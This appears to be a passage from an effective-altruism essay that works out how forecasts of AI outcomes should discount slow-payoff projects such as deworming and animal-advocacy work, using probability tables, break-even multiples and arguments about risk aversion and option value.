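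**A halt in progress.** The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 20 per cent chance that, by 2100, most of the panel still won't agree that AGI exists. Recent progress makes an early halt look less likely. According to *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, progress has been closer to the most bullish forecasts of a few years ago than to the cautious ones. Economists gave a 39 per cent chance to the slowest of three scenarios for 2030, but this is weak evidence for a halt. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises an equivalent set of scenarios because even the slowest assumes a lot of progress.

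### Adding the cases together

To include all these cases, give each one a probability and estimate what share of the gain would survive in it. Then:

expected share that survives = sum over all cases of (probability × share that survives)

This applies to benefits after the transition. Any that arrive earlier count in full.

The table uses two forecasts. "Few outcomes" is based on odds for 2050 that Dickens gave in the comments on Vaintrob and West's review: 50 per cent that everyone dies, 15 per cent that people become uploaded minds or something similar, 15 per cent that humans remain but food is completely different, 15 per cent that there is no AGI, and very little for anything else. The uploads and the new food are both classed as utopia. "Many outcomes" roughly follows Metaculus and divides AI-Dystopia among three cases. The surviving shares are invented.

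| Case | Few outcomes | Many outcomes | Share of deworming gain that survives | Share of attitude gain that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 50% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| Utopia | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Slow or partial transformation | 2% | 27% | 80% | 80% |
| Wealth not shared | 1% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| AI serves a few | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lock-in of present conditions | 1% | 4% | 80% | 1,000% |
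| Halt in progress | 15% | 12% | 90% | 90% |

A share can be more than 100 per cent. If people fix the values of future AIs while concern for animals is unusually high, that concern could last much longer than it would have without AI, so the table counts it as ten times as valuable. A halt gets less than 100 per cent because, as West pointed out, some of the things that could stop AI, such as a large nuclear war, would ruin other plans too.

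| Gain | Expected share, few outcomes | Expected share, many outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher pay after deworming | 17% | 43% |
| Moral attitudes, if lock-in makes them ten times as valuable | 26% | 81% |
| Moral attitudes, if lock-in is as likely to do harm as good | 16% | 41% |
| Moral attitudes, if lock-in does ten times as much harm | 6% | 1% |

Even with odds close to Dickens's, deworming keeps a sixth of its later value. About four fifths of that remaining value comes from the chance of a halt, which he explicitly allows for in his essay.

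The estimate for moral attitudes is much less stable. When many outcomes are possible, lock-in has a probability of only 4 per cent but accounts for half of the expected value. If lock-in preserved a harmful version of people's concern for animals, it would cancel nearly everything attitudes achieve in the other cases. An advocate would therefore learn more by finding out whether a campaign's lasting effects are good than by refining the odds of extinction.

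James Özden drew a different practical lesson from Dickens's essay. He argued that if the world becomes that strange, today's advocates will have little effect on what happens to animals, so most of the difference they can make is in worlds that stay fairly normal. The calculation supports this for a choice between two slow projects. If AI would erase both in the same cases, those cases don't affect which project is better. They do matter in a choice between slow work and fast work.

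### How much more slow work must promise

Suppose a fast project produces a benefit F before the transition. A slow one produces L afterwards, unless AI erases it, and the chance of that is r. The slow project is better when:

L × (1 − r) > F

L ÷ F > 1 ÷ (1 − r)

| Chance that AI erases the gain | How many times the fast benefit the slow project must promise |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
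| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The two-outcome argument sets r at 100 per cent, so no slow project is worth choosing, however large its promised gain. But someone who sets r at 90 per cent should still choose a slow project if its promised gain is more than ten times that of a fast one. If part of the gain might survive, the share expected to survive replaces 1 − r. The promised gain from deworming would then have to be about six times that of a fast project under the forecast with few outcomes, and 2.3 times under the forecast with many.

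An animal advocate who posted a short draft on the EA Forum in 2026 reached a lower figure. The advocate doubted that many people would put the chance of no very significant change within ten years below 10 per cent. In that case, the draft concluded, a long-term project with more than five times the expected value of a short-term one should still win. The correct multiple at 10 per cent is ten. Five would be right if the chance were 20 per cent, or if about 11 per cent of the gain survived even in the worlds that changed. (If "expected value" already includes the risk from AI, anything above one is enough.)

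Later in the draft, the advocate guesses that AI improves the case for short-term work by a factor of three or four, which corresponds to a 67 to 75 per cent chance of erasure. The mistake matters for a project expected to achieve seven times as much as its rival, but not for the advocate's broader conclusion that AI doesn't rule out all slow work.

The draft also points out that slow projects were risky before anyone worried about AI. A plan that pays off in fifteen years may need continued funding, stable politics, working democratic institutions, human influence over natural habitats and policymakers who care about the environment. If each of these five conditions has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each year, the chance that all of them last fifteen years is about 22 per cent. Even without AI, then, the project has to promise about 4.5 times as much as a fast one. An even chance of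 erasure by AI raises that to about nine times. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, but a country that loses its democracy may lose its research funding as well, so the true chance that all five survive is probably higher. Still, a donor who has ignored these risks should discount for them, whatever they think about AI.

Some donors would prefer fast projects even when slow ones do more good on average, because they dislike the thought of having made no difference. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion. A 5 per cent chance of producing 400 units of benefit is worth 20 on average, twice as much as a certain 10, but a donor who takes that chance will probably achieve nothing. The animals have no reason to share this preference, since it makes no difference to them which donor helped. A group of donors can also reduce the risk by backing twenty such projects,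 which gives a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds if the projects are independent. Funding some fast work as well would protect the group against the risk that AI erases all twenty at once.

The advocate's other reason to keep some slow work going is option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. If the Wild Animal Initiative lost all its funding, the study of wild animal welfare might not recover, which would be a loss if the world stayed normal. Suppose a full research programme costs 50 units and produces 200 only if the world stays fairly normal, which has a 10 per cent chance. Funding it all now loses 30 units on average. Spending 5 units to keep a few researchers employed, and funding the rest only once the world looks normal, gains about 10 on average.

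Adding a bonus for option value to those 10 units would count the same benefit twice, as the advocate feared. The example also assumes that the main programme can wait. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* cautions that people can't always postpone work for long timelines without losing something. If the research takes fifteen years, a funder who waits ten years to see what AI does will get the results ten years late.
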